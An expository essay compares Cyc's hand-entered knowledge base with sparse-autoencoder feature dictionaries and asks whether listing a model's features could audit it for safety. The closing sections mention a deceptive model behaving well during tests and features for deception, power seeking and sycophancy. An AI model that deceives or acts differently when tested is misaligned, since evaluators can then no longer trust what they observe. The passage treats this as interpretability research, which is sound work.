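# Whether sparse-autoencoder feature dictionaries inherit the scaling problem of hand-built knowledge bases

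## Two catalogues of readable parts: Cyc's assertions and a network's features

Cyc is an artificial-intelligence project whose staff write down everyday knowledge, one statement at a time, in a formal language. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it with Mary Shepherd in 1984. He believed that a computer could not understand ordinary text, or learn much from it, without knowing many facts that people never bother to state.

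Sparse autoencoders are a much newer tool. They are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, aiming to split that activity into a long list of parts and give each part a short label.

Cyc and sparse autoencoders have little in common technically, but both produce a very long list whose entries a person can read one at a time. Someone who can read every part of a system might hope to predict what the whole system will do, and perhaps also what it will never do. Cyc is a good test of that hope because its parts were readable from the start.

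### Assertions and inference in Cyc

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of the facts his staff were typing in, such as that people have to be awake to eat and that nobody can remember an event that has not happened yet. Another was that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers already know them. Lenat wanted them because much ordinary language is ambiguous without them. For example, "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the pen is in the box", and a reader needs to know a little about boxes and pens to tell which is meant.

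Such a statement becomes an assertion once someone translates it into CycL, Cyc's formal language. The *Glossary* from Cycorp, Cyc's developer, compares assertions to English sentences that state facts or principles, except that each assertion has one intended meaning and makes its context explicit. CycL's vocabulary consists of terms, most of which are constants, names that somebody has introduced for a concept (Dog) or an individual (Snoopy). Functions build further terms from existing ones. For example, applying LiquidForm to nitrogen gives a term for liquid nitrogen, so nobody has to invent a new name. The terms and assertions make up the knowledge base, which by 1995 held about a million hand-entered assertions.

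A real assertion looks like this:

`(#$isa #$Wood #$ExistingStuffType)`

It comes from the *Upper CYC Ontology flat file*, a listing of Cyc's most general concepts that Cycorp released in 1997. The characters #$ mark a constant, and "isa" means "is an instance of". In English, the assertion means that wood is a kind of thing that can be divided in space or time into parts of the same kind. If someone saws a piece of wood in two, both pieces are wood, and the original piece during a single minute of 1996 is also wood. Cyc classifies books differently, as ExistingObjectType. A copy of *Moby Dick* remains a copy from one minute to the next, but cutting it into ten pieces does not produce ten copies.

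Lenat's peanut butter behaves like the wood and his table like the book. He gave the pair in English only, but in the same notation it would come out roughly as follows:

`(isa PeanutButter ExistingStuffType)`
`(isa Table ExistingObjectType)`

Assertions do nothing by themselves; a program called the inference engine combines them to answer queries. If the query is a complete sentence, the engine looks for a proof of it, and if the sentence contains a variable, the engine looks for terms that would make it true.

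Suppose the knowledge base also records that Lump1 is peanut butter, that Half1 is a portion of Lump1, and that peanut butter is a kind of food. Two general rules then do the work. One covers stuff types: as Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, explain, any portion of an instance is also an instance, at least down to some granularity. (A single molecule from the lump is not peanut butter.) The other rule fixes the meaning of "genls", the relation between a collection and a larger collection that contains it. Without its quantifiers, and with friendlier variable names, it reads:

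`(implies (and (genls ?SMALL ?BIG) (isa ?X ?SMALL)) (isa ?X ?BIG))`

Whatever belongs to the smaller collection belongs to the larger one. The inference takes two steps.

1. PeanutButter is a stuff type, Lump1 is peanut butter and Half1 is a portion of Lump1. Therefore `(isa Half1 PeanutButter)`.
2. `(genls PeanutButter Food)` holds, and step 1 has put Half1 in PeanutButter. Therefore `(isa Half1 Food)`.

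Cyc inferred the conclusion without anyone typing it in. A user can call up its justification, which lists the supports behind the answer, and in a case like this can read every line.

Step 1 does not apply to half a table, because Table is not a stuff type, so the engine has no proof that the half is a table. Lenat made the stronger statement that the half is *not* a table. To derive that, somebody has to add a rule about object types or make the program treat whatever it cannot prove as false.

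Cyc can derive many more statements than its staff entered. In 1995 it had terms for about a thousand occupations. Lenat's staff entered one assertion saying that occupations are more or less separate from one another, plus a thousand like "surgeons are doctors", so they did not have to enter about a million like "doctors are rarely plumbers". For this reason, Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. A person could also read every assertion without seeing everything the engine can derive from them.

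Most of Cyc's assertions hold only by default. For example, people can normally see someone else's nose but not their heart, though the heart is visible during heart surgery and neither is visible in total darkness. Cyc handles such exceptions partly through contexts, which state assumptions such as adequate light and healthy people, and partly by having its inference engine treat an assertion as true until it finds evidence to the contrary. When there are arguments for and against a conclusion, the engine compares them. A reader can therefore learn from a single assertion what normally holds in some context, but whether that assertion decides a particular query depends on the rest of the knowledge base.

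### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts its input into short pieces of text called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer does fixed arithmetic on the lists, using weights set during training. At the end, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nothing in the model resembles the assertion about wood. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space.

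Labelling the individual entries, or neurons, mostly fails with language models, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and no short label describes them all accurately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an older image-recognition network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

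One explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs with 20 features of declining importance and trained a network to compress each input to 5 numbers and then reconstruct the original 20. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. Then they added a ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This changed nothing when every feature was present on every input. But when they made the features rare, the network began to represent more than 5, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements.

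This packing causes interference. If two directions overlap, activity in one feature looks like some activity in the other. This is less of a problem when features are rare. If three independent features are each present on 5 per cent of inputs, about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, so there is seldom anything to confuse. If each is present on half of inputs, 57 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain two or more, and interference becomes a much larger problem.

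Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons have mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which superposition could not arise, and they still found such neurons. They explain this with an example of a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely situations A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token.

- If the neuron turns on for A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
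- If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training rewards a language model for good prediction, and it favors neurons with two meanings because a neuron that a person can label may predict worse. After much effort, Bricken and colleagues gave up on building networks with neurons that each had a single meaning.

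### The sparse autoencoder

They chose instead to leave the language model alone and to train a second network on its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix of weights, b_d and b_e are fixed offsets, and f(x) is a list of n strengths, none of them negative. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

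x̂ = b_d + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_n(x) d_n

A feature in an SAE is a direction d_i, which is a vector of length 1, together with a strength f_i(x) on each input. It fires on an input when its strength there is above zero. The full set of n features is the feature dictionary. Normally n is larger than the number of neurons, and it was eight times larger in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Researchers use "feature" both for these dictionary entries and for the properties that they suppose the network itself represents. They hope that the entries match the properties, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

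Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + … + f_n(x))

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, scaled by the number λ. The penalty makes most strengths zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" means. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of entries on every input, in combinations no one could read. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

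The penalty also makes the strengths come out slightly too low. For a single feature whose true strength is s, the sum (s − f)² + λf is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Another common design drops the penalty, and on each input its encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

Neither design refers to meaning, or to what the language model later does with the activation. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether the features are readable. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, comparable to the test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found none that satisfied them.

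### An example with three directions

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a plane, with three features sharing two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement according to Elhage and colleagues is an equilateral triangle, in which the directions lie 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−½, √3/2), d_3 = (−½, −√3/2)

Each of the two coordinates represents more than one feature. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two, so even this tiny network has entries with mixed meanings.

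We can build an SAE by hand with its offsets set to zero. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions and applies a ReLU. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½ (cos 120°).

| Features really present | Activation | Projections onto d_1, d_2, d_3 | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
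| 2, at strength 2 | 2d_2 | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2d_2, exact |
| 1 and 2, at strength 1 each | d_1 + d_2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½(d_1 + d_2), half the true length |
| 1, 2 and 3, at strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0), exact |

In the first case, feature 2 contributes −1 to each of its neighbours, the ReLU sets both negative values to zero, and the SAE recovers the feature exactly. In the second case, two features are present and each reduces the other by ½, so both come back at 0.5 instead of 1. The activation has length 1 and the reconstruction has length ½, which leaves an error of length ½. A person reading the strengths would see two faint features when both were at full strength, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.6 would not go off.

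The dictionary contains all the right directions, and strengths of 1 and 1 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the encoder's single pass does not find those strengths. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix the second case but break the first, where feature 2 would come out at 4 instead of 2. Slower methods can search for the best combination, although solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker single-pass encoder, partly because it can handle more data and partly because a stronger search might find features that the language model itself cannot access, since the model also has to read its activations with quick, simple arithmetic.

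No search would help with the third case, because the three directions cancel and the activation is the same as if no feature were present. The reconstruction error is zero even though all three strengths are wrong. A low error shows that the SAE has rebuilt the activation well, but it may not have found what produced it.

### Where labels come from

A trained SAE gives each feature a direction and measures how strongly it fires on a given text, but it doesn't label the feature. To write a label, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. If the passages are all in Korean, the label might be "Korean text". A person can write the label or ask another language model to write one from the passages.

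A label is thus a hypothesis that someone has formed from examples. Bricken and colleagues require more before they count a set of features as useful for interpretation. They want a description of when each feature fires that holds on varied text, including text written to test it. They also want to know how the feature affects later layers, and that effect should fit the description. Finally, the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The passages on which a feature fires are evidence mainly about the first requirement, so the researchers published each feature's effect on the model's predictions next to those passages.

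### What each system runs on

Cyc's assertions and a network's labelled features relate quite differently to the systems they belong to, though a page of one looks rather like a page of the other on a screen.

Cyc's inference engine reasons directly from its assertions. If someone deletes `(genls PeanutButter Food)`, the engine can no longer conclude that Half1 is food, unless another chain of assertions leads to that conclusion. When the engine adds a derived assertion to the knowledge base, Cyc also records the assertions that the new one depends on.

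The assertions that people read are not literally the data that Cyc's engine processes. Cycorp distinguishes the epistemological level, in which Cyc exchanges knowledge with its users, from the heuristic level, in which it stores that knowledge and reasons with it. One program translates from the first level to the second, much as a compiler does, and another translates back into a logically equivalent sentence. Cyc also does some of its work in ordinary program code. For example, PlusFn is a term in the knowledge base, but code does the adding. The readable assertions are therefore not all there is to Cyc, but its programmers wrote the translation between the two levels to preserve logical content, and they can inspect it.

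A feature dictionary is a learned description of a language model, and the model doesn't use it to run. Removing the SAE leaves the model's text unchanged, because the model computes with its own weights and activations. Those activations include whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example above, the network would still compute with the full d_1 + d_2, even though the SAE's description contained only half of it.

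Researchers can test a feature's label by experiment. They change the feature's strength, write the altered activation back into the network, and see whether the output shifts as they would expect from the label. If it does, they have good evidence that the feature corresponds to something the model uses. Bricken and colleagues argue that several of their features are causal units in this sense. They leave open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they note that similar features appear in different models, which suggests that features have some existence beyond any one model. The question is simpler for the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, who put the features into the data themselves. They did not claim to know how much of what they found carries over to real networks.

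Correcting a false feature label doesn't change the language model, because the label is only someone's description of part of it, whereas correcting a false assertion in Cyc changes the system itself and may change its answers.

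## What went wrong as Cyc grew

Lenat expected Cyc to become easier to extend as it grew. Someone who has already entered lions can add tigers by copying the lion entry and changing a few details, and in a large enough knowledge base almost every new entry would have a similar one to copy. Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd published a plan based on this idea in *AI Magazine* in 1985. The plan included numbers, so we can see fairly precisely where events departed from it.

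Cyc's scaling problem consisted of four difficulties. The knowledge base was always missing a great deal, skilled people had to add to it by hand, inference took longer as assertions multiplied, and nobody could tell from reading the assertions what the whole system would conclude. These difficulties interacted, since every assertion that filled a gap also gave the inference engine more to search, but the evidence for each is different.

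### The plan and the counts

Lenat's group planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They would first encode 400 articles themselves, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible, writing down what each article stated and what its author assumed readers already knew. They expected to have about 10,000 entries by the end of this stage, half of them common sense. A team of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then add the other 99 per cent of the articles by copying and editing. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years.

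The plan depended most on a forecast of how many new common-sense entries each article would require. In autumn 1985 the average was still dozens. The group guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles, so the rest of the encyclopedia would need fewer than 3,000 more. They wrote that if the rate didn't fall, they might need a new way to organise common sense to stop it from exploding in size.

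In 1986 Lenat gave a larger estimate for completing Cyc as a whole: at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

The later figures come from sources of uneven quality. Stanford Magazine published some in 2002. Others come from a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, which was an attempt to work out how much Cyc had grown since an outsider examined it in 1994. The writer David Auerbach gave a count in a *Nautilus* article, which is excerpted in the Afflictor blog post *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes the state of the project a month before Lenat's death and is the best source for its last years under him. The most complete set of totals comes from Yuxi Liu, whose critical history of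 Cyc is quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

| Date | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years needed, probably twice that | Lenat |
| 1994–95 | about 1 million assertions | Lenat |
| 2001 | 1.4 million assertions | the mailing-list post |
| 2002 | 600 person-years and $60 million spent | Stanford Magazine |
| more than 25 years in | 5 million assertions | Auerbach, in Afflictor |
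| 2017 | about 24.5 million assertions | later summaries of the project |
| 2023 | tens of millions of assertions, 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |
| 2025 | about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu, in Tsai |

These figures can't all be counts of the same thing. The mailing-list post says the knowledge base was three times as large in 2001 as in 1994, which implies fewer than half a million assertions in 1994, but Lenat's figure for about the same time is a million. The post also says that Cyc's staff had recently shrunk the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies, so the count depended heavily on when it was made. Auerbach's 5 million and the 24.5 million of 2017 are at most eight years apart, so either the staff suddenly began adding assertions faster or the two counts were made by different rules.

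Even after any reasonable correction, Lenat's 1986 estimate was rather good for effort but far too low for the number of assertions. The 2,000 person-years are at the upper end of what he predicted, but they produced between 60 and 120 times as many assertions as he had thought necessary, and Cyc was still not complete.

### Coverage

The first article that Lenat's group encoded was three sentences about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air. The article left out a surprising amount of background knowledge, such as the fact that fuels vary widely in colour and solidity but all store energy for later use. It also left out that people run an industrial process only if its products are worth more than its inputs, or if they want its immediate effect.

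Longer articles also had gaps between sentences. A reader who learns that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened will assume that Wellington heard the news. To justify this inference, the group entered the fact that news of famous people travels, especially to their rivals. Then they asked why anyone would pass the news on, which led them to build a hierarchy of human goals that included curiosity and self-aggrandisement. They reported that such chains of explanation ended fairly quickly in basic facts about motives, economics and everyday physics.

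Even if the chains end, most of the facts in them hold only by default, so someone also has to enter the exceptions. Auerbach gives the example of cats that don't have four legs and describes the resulting work as snowballing.

Lenat's estimates of how much knowledge would be enough differ by a factor of 400. The lowest, from 1986, is 250,000 rules. He also used the slogan "Intelligence is ten million rules", and Auerbach reports him as saying that Cyc would need 100 million assertions to reason as a person does. If that last figure and Liu's totals are right, Cyc is still missing 70 million assertions. At the average rate so far, a team of 50, roughly the size Cycorp maintained for four decades, would take a little over ninety years to add them.

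None of this directly measures how often Cyc lacked a fact it needed. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, came closest to measuring this when he visited in 1994. He brought a list of questions for Cyc, but according to the mailing-list post, the session hardly got to them. Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that neither Cyc's reasoning nor its knowledge was as good as advertised. Based on Pratt's report, the post put Cyc's coverage at less than a third of what Lenat's publicity had led Pratt to expect.

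Pratt's visit was one short session with no scoring, so it is weak evidence about how large the gap was. It is also old, and most of the assertions in the later counts were added after it. But nearly three decades later, when Cyc was much larger, Lenat and Marcus conceded that its knowledge base, though deep and broad, was often not deep and broad enough. They wrote this in an article recommending Cyc.

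### The cost of entering knowledge

Cycorp's ontologists, who write Cyc's assertions, first had to work out what to write. They examined random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". The ontologist learns from this that horses have heads, that barns don't, and that barns have roofs.

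Next, the ontologist tries to make each statement as general as possible while keeping it true by default. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalizing further would be a mistake, because different objects can share a price or a country of origin. The ontologist can also use the horse example to come up with new assertions, such as that an animal normally has one head and keeps it for life.

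Cycorp used a generalisation for animals, as Lenat had for occupations. It connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. This avoided roughly a hundred million separate rules like "mooses are not mice".

At 2,000 working hours per person-year, Lenat's 1986 forecast works out to eight hours per rule. Liu's totals work out to about eight minutes and just under seven dollars per assertion. The comparison is rough, because a "rule" in 1986 may have been a bigger unit than an assertion in 2023, and software increasingly helped with the work. If it is even approximately fair, entering each assertion became much faster, but the project still took 2,000 person-years because Cyc needed so many more assertions.

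Hiring more people did not help much. The 1985 plan relied on a large group of lightly trained staff and warned that continued failure to use them well could be fatal. When Cycorp later experimented with bigger teams, total output generally fell, which Lenat and Marcus blame on poorer coherence and longer reporting chains. Somebody still had to check every assertion by hand for correctness, generality and the contexts where it applied.

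Lenat also hoped that others would avoid this labour by building their programs on Cyc. In the late 1990s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called High-Performance Knowledge Bases, whose participants could reuse earlier material, including Cyc's. A study of the programme's first year found that how much prior knowledge helped depended on its kind and on several other factors. This is a modest result for a system meant as a foundation for later software. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) still described encoding knowledge as time-consuming and expensive, and reuse as a possible way to reduce the cost.

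Vulcan, a company belonging to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran Project Halo to find out how well existing methods could turn a textbook into a program that answers questions. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) reports on a six-month pilot that began in 2002. Teams from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each encoded the same part of a first-year college chemistry syllabus. *Project Halo Update* gives the length of that part as 70 pages. The three systems were then tested on questions they had not seen before, and answered between 30 and 50 per cent of them correctly.

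By then Cycorp had been accumulating common-sense knowledge for eighteen years, but its system still scored in the same range as its rivals. A chemistry exam is a poor test of common sense, but a better test of whether a large base of general knowledge makes specialised knowledge easy to add. On that question, the result is discouraging, although even 30 per cent on unseen college-level questions was some achievement in 2002. In the next phase, Vulcan addressed the cost of entering knowledge with a system that let physicists, chemists and biologists write it themselves.

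### The cost of inference

Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. An example from Lenat and Marcus shows why the search is hard. To infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc needs six everyday rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy.

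A general theorem prover answers the question by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining statements until it reaches a contradiction.

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children. Therefore people love their daughters.
2. The girl is this person's daughter. Therefore the person loves her.
3. The person sees her walk for the first time, so the person knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant. Therefore the person is happy.
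4. Happy people smile. Therefore the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

(The prover takes a few more steps than this, because it combines only two statements at a time.)

The argument is easy to follow once someone has picked out the right statements. The six rules, the description of the scene and the negated question form only 28 pairs to try. A knowledge base of 24.5 million assertions has about 300 trillion. A well-designed program can ignore most of them, but each conclusion it draws can be combined with other statements, so the search keeps widening.

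Most designers of such systems get speed by using a simpler language. Cycorp refused, because simple languages lose distinctions that people make without noticing. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A formal language can express this difference only if it has quantifiers, which state whether everyone shares one thing or each person has their own. CycL has quantifiers and also allows statements about other statements.

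Lenat and Marcus call the assumption that one representation would work for all knowledge a trap, because it committed Cyc's developers to searching for a fast, general reasoning method that probably does not exist. The developers wrote many narrow methods instead. Cyc's heuristic level had 20 of these special-purpose reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One special reasoner handles relations that carry over along a chain, such as location. If Austin is in Texas and Texas is in the United States, Austin is in the United States. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to follow dozens of links. The special reasoner works out all the pairs in advance and looks up the answer. This uses more storage, because twelve places, each inside the next, need 11 assertions but produce 66 pairs. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic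 formula or balance chemical equations.

When a query arrives, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress works on it, and then the process repeats on whatever remains. Cyc interrupts any reasoner that exceeds its time limit. This way, Cyc can often produce arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. If a new application is still too slow, Cycorp's staff show the slow chain of reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoid it, and often turn the answer into another reasoner. Making inference faster therefore required more skilled labour.

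The general prover stayed available as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013. The only effect they report is that Cyc sometimes runs a bit faster.

But without a general prover, we can conclude less from an unanswered query. Given unlimited time, a complete prover for first-order logic (the standard logic of quantifiers) will find a proof of anything that follows from its assertions. No prover can do this for all of CycL, which is more expressive, and no one has unlimited time anyway. A collection of narrow reasoners with time limits lacks this guarantee even in principle. When Cyc finds no argument for a conclusion, the conclusion may still follow from its assertions by a proof that none of the reasoners found.

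### Knowing what the whole would conclude

The evidence for this last difficulty is indirect, since it comes from how Cyc's staff worked. Under the 1985 plan, staff encoding an article would also collect questions that anyone who had read it should be able to answer. They would put these questions to Cyc and fix whatever it got wrong. Occasionally they would also repeat the questions from earlier articles. This retesting would have been unnecessary if they could tell from reading a new assertion which old answers it would affect.

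Lenat and Marcus give an example of such a disturbance. Fred is a Spaniard, and most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, so Cyc can argue that Fred does too. Fred also lives in Vitoria. If someone now adds that most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, Cyc can also construct an argument for Basque, which it ranks higher because it is more specific. A third argument, that Fred probably doesn't speak Basque because few people do, is too general to win. The answer about Fred has changed, even though the assertion about Spaniards is still true and anyone checking it would find nothing wrong.

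A person can work out the result of three arguments in advance. Cyc's staff could not do this for the whole knowledge base, where one more step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. A tool warned ontologists when a new assertion appeared to contradict existing knowledge. They found these warnings useful because a contradiction often meant that two statements belonged in different contexts. By 2023, Cycorp had named about 10,000 such contexts, each of which had to be free of outright contradictions, though the knowledge base as a whole did not.

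Bad answers can also arise without contradictions. Lenat and Marcus warn that a long chain of reasoning can go wrong when each of its steps is only usually true. If each step in a hundred-step argument held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the entire chain would hold only about 37 per cent of the time, even though every assertion in it could pass inspection.

The general prover is perhaps the most telling case. When Lenat's team looked further back, they found that its queries had been timing out for decades. Although they had built the system and had full access to its assertions and code, they discovered by watching what happened to queries that one of its main components was useless. They could still study any single answer through its justification, which Lenat and Marcus present as a great advantage for auditing.

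### Narrow successes and missing tests

Cyc did better on limited subjects. In 2007, the Cleveland Clinic began using it to help researchers search records of heart and chest surgery. The program turns a question in ordinary English into CycL fragments with variables to fill in. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a request for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation on the sac around the heart. The system was supposed to find suitable patients for clinical studies and explain its choices. Cyc's general knowledge was not enough for this, and the developers had to add medical knowledge and a new interface.

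Cycorp and the clinic also worked together for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical methods had found many links between genetic mutations and diseases, but a lot of these were noise. Cyc took one proposed link at a time and looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene, whose protein affects a reaction, which ten steps later interferes with bone turnover and leads to early osteoporosis. These chains often predicted something else that researchers could check, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus say that explaining a given link was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to come up with plausible chains unguided. Cyc could skip much of the search because the statistical methods had already supplied both ends of the chain.

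According to a person with inside knowledge of the company, its other successes also came in narrow fields with a lot of data and many simple inferences to make, such as that two people have probably met if they worked on the same project at the same time. Cyc could find such connections in seconds, where people would need weeks. Most of this comes only from developers or insiders. Auerbach wrote that Cyc's knowledge base had no significant applications, which seems too harsh given the clinical work. Liu accepts that Cycorp had paying customers but argues that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as IBM and Oracle also sold.

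Outsiders had restricted access to Cyc, so its defenders can argue that it was never properly tested, but access was not impossible. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because the system was closed. Cycorp released a free subset, OpenCyc, in 2002. Ten years later it contained about two million facts, but most only stated what belongs to which category, so trying OpenCyc was not the same as trying Cyc. Cycorp said it withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 because people confused the two. From 2006, researchers could also get ResearchCyc, which held more of the knowledge, at no charge. Liu writes that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks.

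The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, saying it needed endless data and could not develop by itself. A decade later, Liu also concluded that the project had failed. Both judge Cyc by Lenat's ambition to build a machine with general intelligence, and by that standard they are probably right. But Cycorp lasted for decades as a company selling systems for limited domains. More outside tests might have shown that Cyc knew more than Pratt found in 1994, but they would not have changed the figures of 2,000 person-years and a million timed-out queries, which Lenat reported himself.

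## The argument for auditing by enumeration

Cyc's staff found out what their system would conclude mainly by putting questions to it, and developers test language models in much the same way, by giving them many inputs and looking at the outputs. This works well for learning about ordinary behaviour but poorly for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on one input in a million, ten thousand randomly chosen tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If all ten thousand outputs are harmless, the developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers ten million questions a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

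The calculation also assumes that users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers. Another problem is that a deceptive model may behave well during tests. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but you can't rely on them.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims safety researchers want to make. That claim covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over a known range of inputs. Olah thinks it might be enough to rule out deliberate failures, though he says it's very unclear how to define them.

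### From inputs to features

Nobody can check a model's inputs one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different inputs of just ten tokens. A list of features is much shorter than a list of the situations they describe. A hundred features, each either on or off, can occur in about 10^30 combinations, but the list has only a hundred entries. Olah's reason for splitting activations into features is that the space of activations is too large to reason about unless researchers can consider its parts separately.

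Elhage and colleagues proposed using such a list for safety in their paper on toy networks. They wrote that someone who could identify every feature in a model would have a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of its computation. In logic, the universal quantifier means "for every", so a person with the complete list could check a claim like "every feature in this model has property P" by going through the entries. They thought this would be a significant step towards showing that a model lacks certain circuits, which are sets of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. They also hoped it would help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for, because an auditor who reads every entry may come across one by accident.

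Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features. Without it, an auditor could find features one at a time, removing each direction from the activations before looking for the next. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, however, removing d_1 sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, √3/2) of d_2 and (0, −√3/2) of d_3. These point in opposite directions, so if both features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the auditor sees neither. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that lists all the features a solution to superposition. Researchers could build models without superposition, which would probably perform much worse, or they could look for the directions after training, as they now do with sparse autoencoders.

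*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this idea enumerative safety. It distinguishes a strong claim, that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, from weaker claims about particular dangers. For example, if researchers could identify all of a model's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't teach anyone to make one. Fairly crude labels might be enough for this, but the list of components would have to be complete, and the model would have to be unable to work out the instructions from ordinary biology and chemistry.

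### Which circuits a deception feature takes part in

The simplest way to use a complete list would be to look for a deception feature and hope not to find one. Elhage and colleagues did not propose this. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour as well. A model with no representation of deceit could hardly summarise a novel about a con artist. They suggested a more subtle claim instead, and the two differ in form:

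- For every feature f, f does not represent deception.
- For every feature f, if f represents deception, then f takes no part in circuits X, Y and Z.

Later findings support their choice. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features for deception, power seeking, sycophancy and unsafe code in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features influenced the model's outputs in ways that fitted their labels. The researchers did not think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits the features take part in.

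The more subtle claim requires a much larger audit. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, somewhat more than the 300 trillion that Cyc's assertions formed in 2017, and a circuit can involve many more than two features. The auditor also has to specify X, Y and Z, which requires knowing in advance which circuits would turn a representation of deceit into a lie. This gives up part of the protection against unforeseen dangers that made the list attractive.

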